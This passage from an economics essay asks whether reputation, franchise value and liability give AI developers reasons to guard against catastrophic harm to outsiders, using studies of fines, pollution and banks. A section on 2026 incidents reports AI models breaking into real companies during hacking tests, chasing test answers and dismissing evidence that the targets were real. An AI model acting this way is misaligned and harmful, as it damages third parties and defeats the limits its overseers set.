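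| 10% | $20 |
| 1% | $200 |
| 0% | No premium is large enough |

Harm to outsiders belongs in the bottom row if buyers don't care about it. A manufacturer may earn a large premium for reliability, but if it would keep that premium after poisoning a river, the premium gives it no reason to protect the river.

Reputation therefore restrains a seller only if buyers care about the harm, find out about it and are still there to buy again. Alexander and Arlen, in *Does Conviction Matter?*, a draft on corporate crime, point out that buyers must also be able to protect themselves by leaving. A customer who hears that a firm has defrauded others can avoid being defrauded by buying elsewhere. But someone who lives beside a factory breathes its fumes whether or not she buys its goods. Leaving may not help a customer avoid price-fixing either, if every supplier took part.

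As with the factory fumes, a subscriber can't escape an AI catastrophe by switching to a more careful developer.

### What share prices show

Researchers usually estimate a reputational penalty from how a company's share price moved when news of its misconduct broke. They work out how the price would have moved given the rest of the market, and attribute any further fall to the news. They then subtract fines, compensation and clean-up costs, and what remains is the reputational penalty. Suppose a company worth $10 billion receives a $50 million fine, and its shares fall by 3% more than the market would explain. Shareholders have lost $300 million, of which $250 million is the reputational penalty.

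The result depends on investors' forecasts, which may be wrong, but it covers every way others might treat the company worse. If investors expect staff to resign, lenders to charge more or governments to cancel contracts, the share price should fall, just as it does when they expect customers to leave.

News of misconduct often comes out over several years, which makes its effect hard to isolate. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015) avoids this problem by using British data from 2001 to January 2011. In that period, the financial regulators usually said nothing in public until they had established misconduct and set the penalty, and private lawsuits rarely followed. Investors therefore learned about the offence and its legal cost on the same day.

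The researchers started with 341 cases. They removed those against individuals and unlisted companies, then those in which news had leaked early or something else had affected the share price, which left 40. In 26 of these, the firm had harmed its customers or investors, for instance by mis-selling financial products. In the other 14, it had harmed outsiders, for instance by failing to guard against money laundering or by trading to move a market price.

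| Average, as a share of the firm's value | Customers or investors harmed (26 cases) | Outsiders harmed (14 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share price over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | None |
| Reputational loss | 2.31% | None |

Over all 40 cases, the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine, but it came entirely from cases where the victims were customers or investors. Fines were slightly heavier when the victims were outsiders, so lighter fines don't explain the difference. Share prices rose slightly in the cases with outside victims, which could easily be chance. Armour and colleagues suggest that investors may also have been relieved that the regulator had not found something worse.

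Firms' losses in value were not significantly larger for offences that had clearly raised profits than for others, such as failing to protect customers' data. The researchers made this comparison to test whether firms that mis-sold products lost value because they had to give up a profitable practice, rather than because people trusted them less.

Fourteen cases are too few to rule out a modest penalty for harming outsiders. The offences also involved little physical harm. A bank's customers may not care that it filed its transaction reports incorrectly, but they might care a great deal if it had killed someone.

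### Pollution

Environmental offences are a better test because they can injure people and damage their homes. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much in market value as they paid in legal penalties. According to a summary of the paper by the asset manager Mirova, the researchers collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and measured share prices over the two days around the first press report. Reports of allegations reduced a company's value by 1.69% on average, and reports of formal charges by 1.58%.

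Investors evidently expected the violations to cost companies money, but legal penalties account for most or all of that cost. The researchers had figures for fines in 148 cases. Where they had data on penalties, fines or damage awards averaged $13.2 million, and the cost of cleaning up or complying with the law averaged $93.6 million, both in 2000 dollars. Legal penalties averaged 2.26% of the company's value, while the average fall in value was only 0.62%, perhaps because investors had already expected some of the penalties. When the researchers left out cases that first became public at settlement, about a fifth of the loss could be attributed to reputation, and that share was statistically indistinguishable from zero. For fraud, by contrast, the same team had earlier attributed more than 90% of the total penalty to lost reputation.

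The losses were larger when the eventual fine was larger, but did not depend on the kind of harm the company had done. If customers had been punishing polluters, we might expect worse kinds of pollution to have led to larger losses even when the fine was the same.

The data end in 2000, and Mirova notes that social media and investors' greater attention to sustainability may have made reputation more important since then. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, partly tested this by reproducing the original result and repeating the analysis on newer violations. Share prices fell less after the newer violations than after the older ones, and there was again no significant reputational penalty on average. Fines had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the value of the companies that paid them, and reputational losses had not made up the difference.

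Share prices are indirect evidence of what customers do. Alexander (1999), in *On the Nature of the Reputational Penalty for Corporate Crime*, looked for press reports that customers, managers or employees had left companies accused of federal crimes. Such reports were more common when the victims were customers, as in fraud, than when they were outsiders, as in environmental crime. This matches the share-price evidence and extends it to staff, although the companies presumably blamed some of the staff who left.

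Armour and colleagues say most research agrees, citing a 2012 survey of the field by Karpoff. They also mention a study of a large sample of corporate lawsuits by Haslem, Hutton and Smith (2015), which found smaller reputational losses than earlier work, possibly because many of the lawsuits were less serious.

If a firm suffers no reputational loss when it harms outsiders, it bears only the share of the harm that the law makes it pay for. VoxEU's *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets*, a summary of the British study for general readers, therefore argues that regulators should impose much heavier penalties for harming outsiders than for harming customers. In the British sample, fines for harming outsiders were only slightly heavier.

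These studies cover publicly listed companies, and mostly offences that were small compared with the harms discussed in the AI debate. Customers who overlook a chemical leak might well boycott a company that had killed thousands of people. The studies do show that customers are often indifferent to smaller harms, which matters because companies get most of their practice at being careful or careless when dealing with those harms.

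### When customers do react

Customers can learn about their own risk from the harm a company does to outsiders. A company that ignores safety rules at its factory may also be ignoring them in its products. Alexander and Arlen accept this, and give the example of a company that falsifies evidence of its pollution. Its customers may then doubt what it tells them about quality. They add that lenders may charge more if a company looks likely to keep breaking the law and paying fines.

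Research on fraud supports this argument. CFA Institute (2014), summarising a study of customers' reactions, reports that when a company commits fraud, its revenue falls and its selling costs rise. The loss was much larger than the fines from US authorities. Corporate fraud often harms investors rather than the people who buy the company's products, so at least some customers seem to react to misconduct that didn't hurt them. However, customers have selfish reasons to avoid a dishonest supplier, which may also lie about delivery dates or go bankrupt. They have fewer such reasons to avoid an honest supplier that pollutes.

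*Hacking corporate reputations* is more of a challenge to the view that only harm to customers matters. It examined data breaches and 2,700 other damaging events recorded by RepRisk, a company that tracks corporate controversies. Share prices fell by 1% to 1.5% around both kinds of event, and more customers left after the RepRisk events. But the RepRisk events include harm to customers as well as to outsiders. The fall in share prices is also about the size that Karpoff and colleagues found for pollution before they subtracted legal penalties. The loss of customers is better evidence that reputation matters, but it doesn't show how many would have left if the events had harmed only outsiders.

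Volkswagen's sales in the United States fell after regulators exposed its emissions fraud in 2015, but it is hard to tell how much of the fall was a response to the harm done to outsiders. The main victims were people who breathed the exhaust, yet Volkswagen had also deceived its customers. They had paid for cars that it advertised as clean, and the scandal threatened the cars' resale value. Volkswagen also stopped selling new diesel cars there, which would have reduced its sales even if no buyer had cared about the fraud. In 2016 the Volkswagen group still sold more cars worldwide than any other carmaker.

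After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, some American drivers boycotted BP's filling stations, although the spill had not made BP's petrol any worse. Alexander and Arlen accept that some customers find a company's conduct so reprehensible that they no longer want to deal with the company, but they think that most customers don't react this way and that the effect fades.

Governments are customers too, and American federal agencies can bar a company from contracts after misconduct. But they can exempt a company from a supposedly mandatory ban, and they may be reluctant to exclude a supplier they depend on.

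Pressure from staff may matter more in AI than in the chemical industry. Frontier developers compete for a small number of researchers, who can easily find work elsewhere and often have strong views about safety. If enough of them refused to work for a careless developer, it would suffer even without losing customers. The pollution studies would not have detected such an effect, because few chemical companies depend so heavily on a few hundred people.

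### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for answers that would help them pass the test, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, thought their main motive was to learn how the test was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). METR also found that about 700 AI agents had joined the attack. The damage went beyond Hugging Face, according to The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies*.

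Other developers had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet, and they dismissed evidence that the systems were real. Meta and Google confirmed break-ins by their own models, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026).

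The victims count as outsiders here because the harm didn't come from using the developers' products. The break-ins also gave customers reason to worry. Businesses give AI agents access to their own files and networks, and an agent that attacks a stranger's system to pass a test might act just as recklessly inside a client's. If AI developers ever lose business because harm to outsiders reveals carelessness, it should have happened in this case.

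OpenAI's published finances show no sign of a large loss. Its revenue in July to September was $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. OpenAI had disclosed its role on 21 July, so customers had ten weeks of that quarter to react. In late September, Axios's *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that sales to businesses had more than doubled since July. That figure may be too high, because the same article put annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion, which OpenAI later revised to about $50 billion, according to *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026). Investors also seemed undeterred, as OpenAI was raising money by November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

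There are some signs of trouble in the other direction:

- In early August, Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reported that the affair was costing OpenAI millions. Even $100 million would be only 1% of one quarter's revenue.
- Later that month, Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*, reported weak growth. But The Information described the third quarter as a rebound from a slow period, which suggests that the slowdown began before the break-in.
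- In December, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reported that growth had stalled again. The headline links this to a new model and not to the events of July.

If that last explanation is right, customers reacted within weeks to a product that disappointed them, after months in which the break-in had no visible effect on sales.

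OpenAI may still have lost business because of the break-in. A loss of 2% of its revenue, or $200 million a quarter, would not be visible in the published totals, because revenue was growing so fast for other reasons. Business customers with annual contracts may not have had a chance to leave yet. OpenAI has no public share price, so researchers can't repeat the studies of fines and pollution on it. Comparing it with Anthropic doesn't help much, because both companies had break-ins. Anthropic's growth slowed in the autumn while OpenAI's recovered, and The Straits Times credited OpenAI's recovery to new models, lower prices and better agents.

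Customers may have had sensible reasons to stay. The model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, and OpenAI has since shelved it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) emphasised that models are more capable of such attacks when developers remove their safeguards. A customer could reasonably think that the product she was paying for was safer. Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI for its help in the investigation rather than urging a boycott. For customers who did want to leave, the obvious alternatives came from Anthropic, Google and Meta, which had all had break-ins of their own. Alexander and Arlen describe the same difficulty for price-fixing.

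The break-in may even have worked as an advertisement. OpenAI argued that models with advanced hacking skills could help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do, and a successful attack on a real company demonstrated those skills.

OpenAI chose to stop one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, and to put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. For a company in a race, the delay could do more harm than losing a few customers. Holmes, Drew and Efrati reported alarm among the staff in *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face AI Hack Spooked Employees*. That alarm may have contributed to the decision, but so may fear of regulators or of another break-in. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, which is a legal consequence rather than a reputational one.

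Customers also depended on luck to hear about the attack. OpenAI didn't know what its models had done until Hugging Face published a blog post, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Hugging Face, a technology company, has the skill to trace an intruder and a large audience to tell. If the models had broken into a small firm that never noticed, neither OpenAI nor its customers might have found out. In Shapiro's formula, the possibility that harm goes unnoticed lowers the chance that buyers react, which raises the premium needed to keep a developer careful.

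### A catastrophe that leaves no market

Reputation works because a seller that cheats can lose later sales. Klein and Leffler noted that this fails if everyone knows when the seller will make its last sale. No premium can keep the seller honest in that sale, so buyers refuse to pay one. The seller then has nothing to lose by cheating in the sale before it, and the same reasoning removes the premium from every earlier sale.

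This collapse depends on knowing when the market will end. If the end date is uncertain, a premium can still keep the seller honest. Suppose the appliance market has a 2% chance of disappearing each year for reasons unrelated to anyone's honesty. The seller then values future sales slightly less, so the premium needed rises from $2 to about $2.86.

An AI catastrophe that destroyed the market would be a harder case because the developer's own carelessness would end the market. Customers would have no catastrophe to punish until it happened, and no customers would be left afterwards. The developer would also lose its future profits, but it would lose them whatever its customers thought, so any fear of that loss would be a fear of ruin rather than of a bad reputation. Customers might survive a smaller catastrophe and be furious, but if the damages had already bankrupted the developer, losing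 their business would do it no further harm.

A developer that expects to win a race may also behave like a seller making its last sale. If it believes its next model will put it too far ahead for competitors to catch up, it has less reason to care whether today's customers will trust it in five years.

Customers could still restrain a developer by reacting to earlier signs of carelessness, such as a break-in during testing. They would have to notice the signs, take them as seriously as they would take a disappointing product, and have a more careful developer to switch to. They would also have to switch while the careless developer's models were still working well for them.

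## Do high profits make a firm careful when others bear most of the loss?

If a catastrophe destroyed a developer, its owners would lose all their expected future profits, even if its customers cared nothing for the victims. Firms with few rivals tend to earn more and so have more to lose, which is one of the main arguments that concentrated markets are safer. People also expect profitable firms to be careful because they can afford to be.

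A firm can afford safety if it has slack, meaning money it can spend without endangering itself. Slack may explain part of the link between airlines' profits and their accident rates, because an airline without spare cash puts off replacing old aircraft. But slack gives a firm no reason to protect strangers. An AI company with billions to spare can instead pay the money to its shareholders or build a bigger model.

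A firm's motive to be careful comes from the future profits it could lose. Economists call profit above what is needed to keep a firm in business a rent, and rents usually come from weak competition. A firm's franchise value is the present value of the future rents it would lose if it failed or a government shut it down. If a firm expects rents of $5 billion a year forever and investors discount future profits at 5% a year, its franchise value is $100 billion. A firm can have franchise value without slack if it is short of cash today but expects large rents later, and a rich company in a dying market can have slack without franchise value.

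### Why banks are the closest test

Deposit insurance makes others bear much of the cost when a bank fails. Because the insurer promises to repay depositors, they have little reason to check what the bank does with their money or to demand more interest from a reckless bank. If the insurer charges every bank the same rate, a risky bank doesn't pay more for its insurance either. Shareholders keep the profits from a risky loan but can lose no more than they invested, so the insurer bears most of the losses.

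Suppose a bank lends $100. Insured depositors supply $95 and shareholders supply the other $5, which is the bank's capital. The bank can lend safely and break even, or it can make risky loans that are equally likely to gain $10 or lose $15. The risky loans lose $2.50 on average. But the shareholders gain $10 if the loans succeed and lose only $5 if they fail, because the deposit insurer covers the other $10. On average, the shareholders gain $2.50 and the insurer loses $5.

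Now suppose the bank also has a franchise value of $8, which disappears if it fails. Failure then costs the shareholders $13, more than the $10 they gain from success, so they prefer to lend safely. If competition reduces the franchise value to $3, failure costs them only $8, and the gamble pays again. In this example, the bank is careful only if its capital and franchise value add up to more than $10.

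Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this argument to explain why American deposit insurance, which had always given banks a reason to gamble, worked well for most of its 50 years and then ran into major problems in the early 1980s. Keeley argued that limits on competition had made a bank's charter, its licence to operate, too valuable to risk. Regulators had capped the interest that banks could pay depositors, and states had kept out banks from elsewhere. As these limits broke down, charter values (the banking term for franchise value) fell, and banks responded by taking more risk and holding less capital.

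Keeley tested this on 85 large bank holding companies (firms that own banks), using data from 1970 to 1986 according to the 1988 working-paper version. The results supported the explanation, and the idea became very influential among bank regulators. But such studies usually infer franchise value from the gap between a bank's market value and the value in its accounts. A bank whose loans are going bad also loses market value, so a low franchise value may be a result of risk as well as a cause. The early 1980s also brought high interest rates and a deep recession, which would have hurt banks whatever their charters were worth.

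### How competition could make banks safer

Boyd and De Nicoló argued in 2005 that economists had overlooked the borrowers. A bank with few rivals charges higher interest on loans, and a borrower who owes more has more reason to take risks.

Suppose a business borrows $100 and can choose between two projects. One returns $112 for certain, and the other returns $120 half the time and nothing otherwise. If the project fails, the owner doesn't have to repay the debt.

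| Interest rate | Owner's profit from the safe project | Owner's average profit from the risky project |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $9 | $8.50 |
| 8% | $4 | $6 |

The owner chooses the safe project at an interest rate of 3% but the risky one at 8%. High rates may also drive away cautious borrowers, leaving the bank with the reckless ones. Competition can therefore make loans safer by lowering rates, even as it reduces the bank's franchise value.

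Later theorists found that this result does not always hold. As Arping (2014) recounts in *Does Competition Make Banks More Risk-Seeking?*, Martinez-Miera and Repullo pointed out that higher rates also bring in more money from the borrowers who repay, which helps the bank absorb its losses on the rest. Wagner showed that the effect can reverse if banks, as well as borrowers, control how risky the loans are.

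This mechanism doesn't seem to have a close parallel in AI. A user who pays more for a subscription doesn't take on a debt that would tempt her to take bigger risks. The evidence on whether bank competition is dangerous therefore reflects both Keeley's mechanism, which might apply to AI developers, and this one, which probably doesn't.

### Comparing banks in the same state

For most of the twentieth century, American states kept out banks from other states. States began admitting them in 1982 through a disorderly series of agreements, and a federal law opened the whole country in 1995. Researchers had often compared states before and after they opened, but a state might have opened because its banks were in trouble, or its economy might have changed at the same time.

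Jiang, Levine and Lin (2017), in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, dealt with this problem by taking distance into account. Banks are more likely to expand into nearby places, so when California admitted banks from Arizona, banks in southern California faced more new competition than those in northern California. The researchers could therefore compare banks in the same state in the same year, so a recession that affected all of California could not explain the differences between them.

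The study covered 446 bank holding companies from 1987 to 1995 and measured risk mainly by how much each company's share price moved from day to day. When competition rose from the 25th percentile to the 75th, this risk increased by 48%. The result also held for smaller banks and for banks that made no acquisitions. Two cruder measures of competition, how concentrated a state's banking market was and whether the state had opened to out-of-state banks at all, showed no clear effect on risk. This may help explain why earlier studies had conflicting results.

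Competition also lowered banks' profits and reduced their franchise value by an estimated 44%. The direction of that estimate is more believable than its size, because Jiang and colleagues describe their measure as the market value of a bank's assets divided by their book value. Shareholders typically own only about a tenth of those assets, so even wiping out their stake would not reduce the ratio by 44%.

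The findings fit Keeley's argument but don't rule out other explanations. Banks facing more competition also lent to more new customers, whom they presumably knew less well, and earned more of their income from activities other than lending, such as trading. They might have done both simply to replace lost income. Bisetti, Karolyi and Lewellen (2019) measured the opening of state banking markets differently and also found that competition reduced profits and increased risk-taking.

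### Careful banks that fail more often

A bank's share price may swing more because the bank is taking more risk, or because its thinner profit margin leaves less to absorb ordinary losses. Arping (2019), in *Competition and risk taking in banking*, showed that these two causes can move in opposite directions.

In the 2014 version of Arping's model, a bank lends out $1 of insured deposits and chooses how carefully to monitor its loans. Its probability of failure is

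p = (1 + r)(1 − s − K)/(mR).

Here *r* is the safe interest rate, *s* is the cost to depositors of moving their money elsewhere (which lets the bank pay them less), *K* is the bank's capital, *m* is how carefully it monitors its loans, and *R* is the return on perfectly monitored loans with the best possible luck.

More competition for deposits lowers *s*. If *K* is 0.10 and *s* falls from 0.10 to 0.02, the term 1 − *s* − *K* rises from 0.80 to 0.88, which makes failure 10% more likely if nothing else changes. The bank may respond by monitoring its loans more carefully, because it is now closer to failure. If it monitors 5% more, it is more careful than before but still about 5% more likely to fail.

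Competition affects the bank's caution in three ways. It lowers franchise value, which encourages recklessness, as Keeley argued. It also raises the interest the bank owes depositors, so the insurer bears more of the loss from a failed gamble. But the greater danger of failure gives a bank that wants to keep its charter a reason to be cautious. Competition can therefore make the bank more or less careful, but in Arping's model it always makes failure more likely.

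For AI, the ambiguous effect of high profits on care matters more than the clear result about failure. High margins can let a bank absorb bad loans and stay open, which spares the insurer any loss, but they can't undo a catastrophe that has killed people. Banking studies that measure failures or swings in share prices include this ability to absorb losses as well as any change in care, so they probably overstate how much competition would change the behaviour of AI developers.

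### Valuable banks that take more risk

*Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents* (De Nicolò, 2025) tested the franchise value hypothesis on a large sample of American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2023. Banks with higher franchise values went on to have less capital and a greater risk of insolvency, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. De Nicolò had co-written the rival theory about borrowers in 2005, but the insolvency result also appears in a second sample. *Bank Risk and Bank Rents* (De Nicolò and Zotova) studied a large sample of listed banks in the United States, Europe and Asia from 1985 to 2017, and found that among banks worth more than their accounts suggested, those with higher valuations had a higher risk of insolvency.

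One possible reason is that some rents come from the government. De Nicolò found higher franchise values both at banks with more power over prices and at banks that benefited more from government guarantees. A guarantee makes a bank more valuable, for example by letting it borrow cheaply. But it can also protect the bank from the consequences of taking risks, so the bank may have little fear of losing its high franchise value.

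Another possible reason is that lenders will lend more to a profitable bank, as Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu pointed out in *Bank Profitability, Leverage Constraints, and Risk-Taking* (2019). Keeley's argument takes the size of a bank's portfolio as given and concerns how risky it will be. But a bank with a steady core business can also borrow against its profits to make a large risky investment on the side. Their earlier paper, *Franchise value and risk-taking in modern banks* (2014), asked why many banks with exceptionally valuable franchises had lost so much on new financial instruments in the 2008 financial crisis.

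The same thing could happen in AI. A developer with high profits can borrow more and raise more from investors, and it can spend the money on larger training runs as easily as on safety. De Nicolò also found that banks with higher rents had higher operating costs, so some of the extra money may be wasted.

The franchise value motive is probably real. De Nicolò's own models still contain it, although they don't imply that more valuable banks are safer overall. The best evidence, from the opening of American banking to competition, suggests that banks took more risk when this reduced their rents. The broader claim that banks with high franchise values are careful has much less support, and the recent data contradict it.

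In *Competition and Stability*, Carletti and Hartmann (2002) surveyed earlier research and found mixed results. They concluded that the effects of competition on stability depend heavily on the case. Historical comparisons don't support a general rule either. One that they cite found that Canada's banking system in the mid-twentieth century was both more efficient and more stable than America's. In more recent decades, Germany's was less competitive than Britain's but more stable.

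The case for merging AI developers to give them more to lose depends on the effect found by Jiang and colleagues also working in reverse. It may, but a merger would also give the new firm more slack and perhaps a better chance of a government rescue, and the banking evidence suggests that either could cancel the benefit.

### How much a developer has to lose

Franchise value, unlike reputation, can restrain a firm whose customers don't care about its victims, so it can still restrain an AI developer when a catastrophe would fall on outsiders. But this works only if the developer would lose its future profits. In banking that happens almost automatically, because the bad loans that hurt the insurer also bankrupt the bank. An AI catastrophe might be harder to trace to a developer. If terrorists used one of several similar models to help them make a weapon, investigators might never find out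 which, and its developer could keep earning rents.

Even when the catastrophe would certainly destroy the developer, franchise value can deter the developer from taking risks only up to the amount that value is worth. In the earlier care model, the remaining risk is inversely proportional to what the firm stands to lose. The table uses the same assumptions as before.

| What the firm stands to lose | Safety spending | Remaining risk | Multiple of society's best risk, if the loss is $10 trillion | Multiple of society's best risk, if the loss is $100 trillion |
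|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $2.3 billion | 1% | 100 | 1,000 |
| $200 billion | $3.0 billion | 0.5% | 50 | 500 |
| $1.75 trillion | $5.2 billion | 0.057% | 5.7 | 57 |

Doubling the firm's value from $100 billion to $200 billion raises its safety spending by about $0.7 billion and halves the risk. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, this reduces society's expected loss by $50 billion, far more than the extra spending. But the remaining risk is still fifty times the level society would choose.

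The last row uses Anthropic, which was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If its owners expected to lose all of that in a $10 trillion catastrophe, they would choose a risk less than six times the level that is best for society, so franchise value would provide much of the incentive for care that customers and courts might fail to provide. If the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, society would want the risk to be ten times lower, but the firm would spend no more on reducing it.

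Market value probably overstates the deterrent, because Anthropic would keep part of its value in most accidents and its managers may care less about shareholders' losses than about their own. The model's assumptions about how well safety spending works are invented, so the ratios between the rows are more informative than the percentages.

The model gives some support to concentration. Two firms worth $100 billion each would together spend $4.6 billion on safety and leave a combined risk of about 2%. If they merged into one $200 billion firm with a single project, it would spend $3.0 billion and leave a risk of 0.5%. The merged firm spends less because it has only one project to make safe. If it kept both projects, much of this advantage would disappear.

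### Profits that depend on speed

Frontier developers' value rests mostly on profits they haven't made yet. OpenAI spent $34 billion and took in $13 billion in 2025 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). It expected to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*).

Anthropic is closer to breaking even. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that the company had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. The company told investors it expected its losses to continue.

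Investors are paying for growth. Anthropic's revenue reached $11.5 billion in a single quarter, compared with nearly $4.6 billion in all of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). Even at that rate, the company would need 38 years of revenue, before costs, to equal its market value in November.

These companies therefore have a great deal to lose even though they earn little or no profit, and they have money to spare only as long as investors keep supplying it. Policymakers who judged the companies' motive to be careful by their current profits would badly underestimate it.

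But franchise value is a weaker deterrent than its size suggests when it depends on growing quickly. Suppose testing a model for longer would cut a developer's chance of a ruinous catastrophe by half a percentage point, but the delay would cost it 2% of its value because some customers would switch to rivals. The extra testing would save the firm only 0.5% of its value on average, so the firm doesn't do it. This is true whether the firm is worth $100 billion or $2 trillion, because the losses from a catastrophe and from the delay both grow in proportion to its value.

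In the care model, by contrast, safety costs the same amount whatever the firm is worth, so a more valuable firm is more careful. Real safety work probably involves both fixed costs and costs that rise with the firm's value. A researcher's salary doesn't rise with the company's share price, but the cost of a three-month delay may. A larger franchise value should therefore lead developers to hire more safety researchers, but it should have much less effect on whether they wait for the results.

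Not all rents depend on speed in this way. A developer whose business customers have built their systems around its models could probably delay a release without losing many of them. Secure rents give a firm more reason to be careful than profits it still has to win, especially if most of those profits will go to whoever arrives first. In this respect, a lasting monopoly might be safer than a fierce contest to become the monopolist.

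### Rescue and desperation

A developer that expects the government to rescue it has less to lose from an accident. If a firm worth $200 billion thinks there is a 50% chance that a rescue would preserve its whole value, its expected loss from a ruinous accident falls to $100 billion. In the care model, it then takes no more care than a firm worth $100 billion that expects no rescue. Larger firms may also expect more help, as Khan's complaint about Boeing implies.

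How a government rescue affects a developer's caution depends on whom it protects. If hospitals or the armed forces depended on the developer's models, the government could keep them running but take the company from its shareholders and dismiss its managers. The shareholders and managers would then lose as much as in a bankruptcy, so they would have the same reason to be careful. If the government instead lent the company money and left its owners in place, they would keep most of their future rents. A promise to replace the owners in any rescue might preserve the deterrent, if the owners believed it.

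A firm close to failure may have almost nothing left to lose. In the banking example, a bank with little capital and little franchise value gained from a gamble that lost money on average. Arping cites a similar observation by Marcus (1984) that weak banks hold little capital to get as much as they can from deposit insurance, while strong banks add capital to protect their charters.

Similarly, in the care model, a developer that stands to lose $10 billion or less spends nothing on safety. A developer worth hundreds of billions could reach that point within months if its investors lost confidence while it was still using up cash. Releasing a powerful model without proper testing might then be its best chance of survival, and if the release went badly, its owners would lose little more than if they had done nothing.

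The most dangerous firm in a competitive market could therefore be one that is falling behind. Merging the two leading developers would give the new company more to lose, but it could also push weaker rivals closer to failure while those rivals still had models that could cause a catastrophe.

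## Can liability and insurance make developers pay for catastrophic risk?

If a developer's profits would survive a catastrophe, only the law would give it a financial reason to prevent one. Customers pay less for a product they know endangers them, but a danger to bystanders doesn't lower the price in the same way. Liability can supply the missing financial pressure because courts can order the firm to compensate victims.

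Courts mostly apply one of two rules. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it was less careful than the law requires. In theory, either rule leads firms to take efficient care, provided victims can show who harmed them and the firm can pay.

Both conditions are in doubt for AI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American firm's open-source model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local company is fairly clearly responsible, but the law has not settled what the American firm owes. Doubts like this reduce the share of the loss that a developer expects to bear. If victims have a one-in-four chance of winning, the developer bears a quarter of the loss on average, and in the care model it leaves four times as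 much risk as it would if it bore the whole loss.

### When damages exceed the firm's assets

A firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages a court could award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed why this makes firms less careful. A firm with $1 billion in assets loses everything whether it causes $1 billion of harm or $20 billion, so it ignores the other $19 billion when it decides how careful to be.

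Liability can still reduce the risk a lot. For example, a firm worth $100 billion might keep all its customers after causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. Without liability, it would lose nothing, so in the care model it would spend nothing on safety and leave a 10% risk. If courts could take everything it owned, it would spend $2.3 billion on safety and cut the risk to 1%, even though it could pay for only 1% of the damage.

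If a catastrophe would destroy a firm's future profits anyway, the threat of damages gives its owners no additional reason to prevent it, because they can lose the firm's value only once. Liability matters most when the developer would otherwise escape loss, for example because the catastrophe left its own business undamaged.

Shavell also found that negligence works better than strict liability when firms can't pay in full. A firm that meets the legal standard owes nothing, so it may meet the standard even if it could pay for only part of the harm. Suppose the law requires the efficient $6.9 billion of safety spending. A firm worth $100 billion would rather spend $2.3 billion and run a 1% risk of losing everything, for a total expected cost of $3.3 billion. Meeting the standard is cheaper only for firms worth at least about $3.7 trillion, or 37% of the possible harm. Under strict liability,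 a firm of that size would leave the risk at 2.7 times the efficient level.

This advantage depends on courts setting the right standard. Trout says that in practice they tend to compare a firm with the rest of its industry, so if every developer spends too little on safety, each can defend itself by pointing to the others. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, are more optimistic, because American courts have sometimes rejected this defence. In a 1932 case, the court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not having a working radio receiver, even though most tugs had none. It reasoned that a receiver cost little compared with the cargo. A judge would find it harder to put a price on an extra month of testing for an AI model that nobody fully understands.

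### Oil wells and chemical plants

Texas oil producers are supposed to plug their wells after use, since an unplugged well can contaminate groundwater. If a producer goes bankrupt before plugging its wells, the job falls to the state. In the early 2000s, Texas began requiring all producers to post a bond, generally between $25,000 and $250,000 depending on how many wells they had. Typically, a surety company guarantees the money and charges risky producers more.

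In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used firm-level data to study what happened when the requirement took effect. About 6% of producers left the market immediately, and these were mostly small firms and more likely to have poor environmental records. Among the firms that stayed, the smallest 80% cut their oil production by about 4% on average, while the largest 20%, which produced most of the oil, did not cut theirs. Environmental outcomes, including some related to groundwater, improved sharply.

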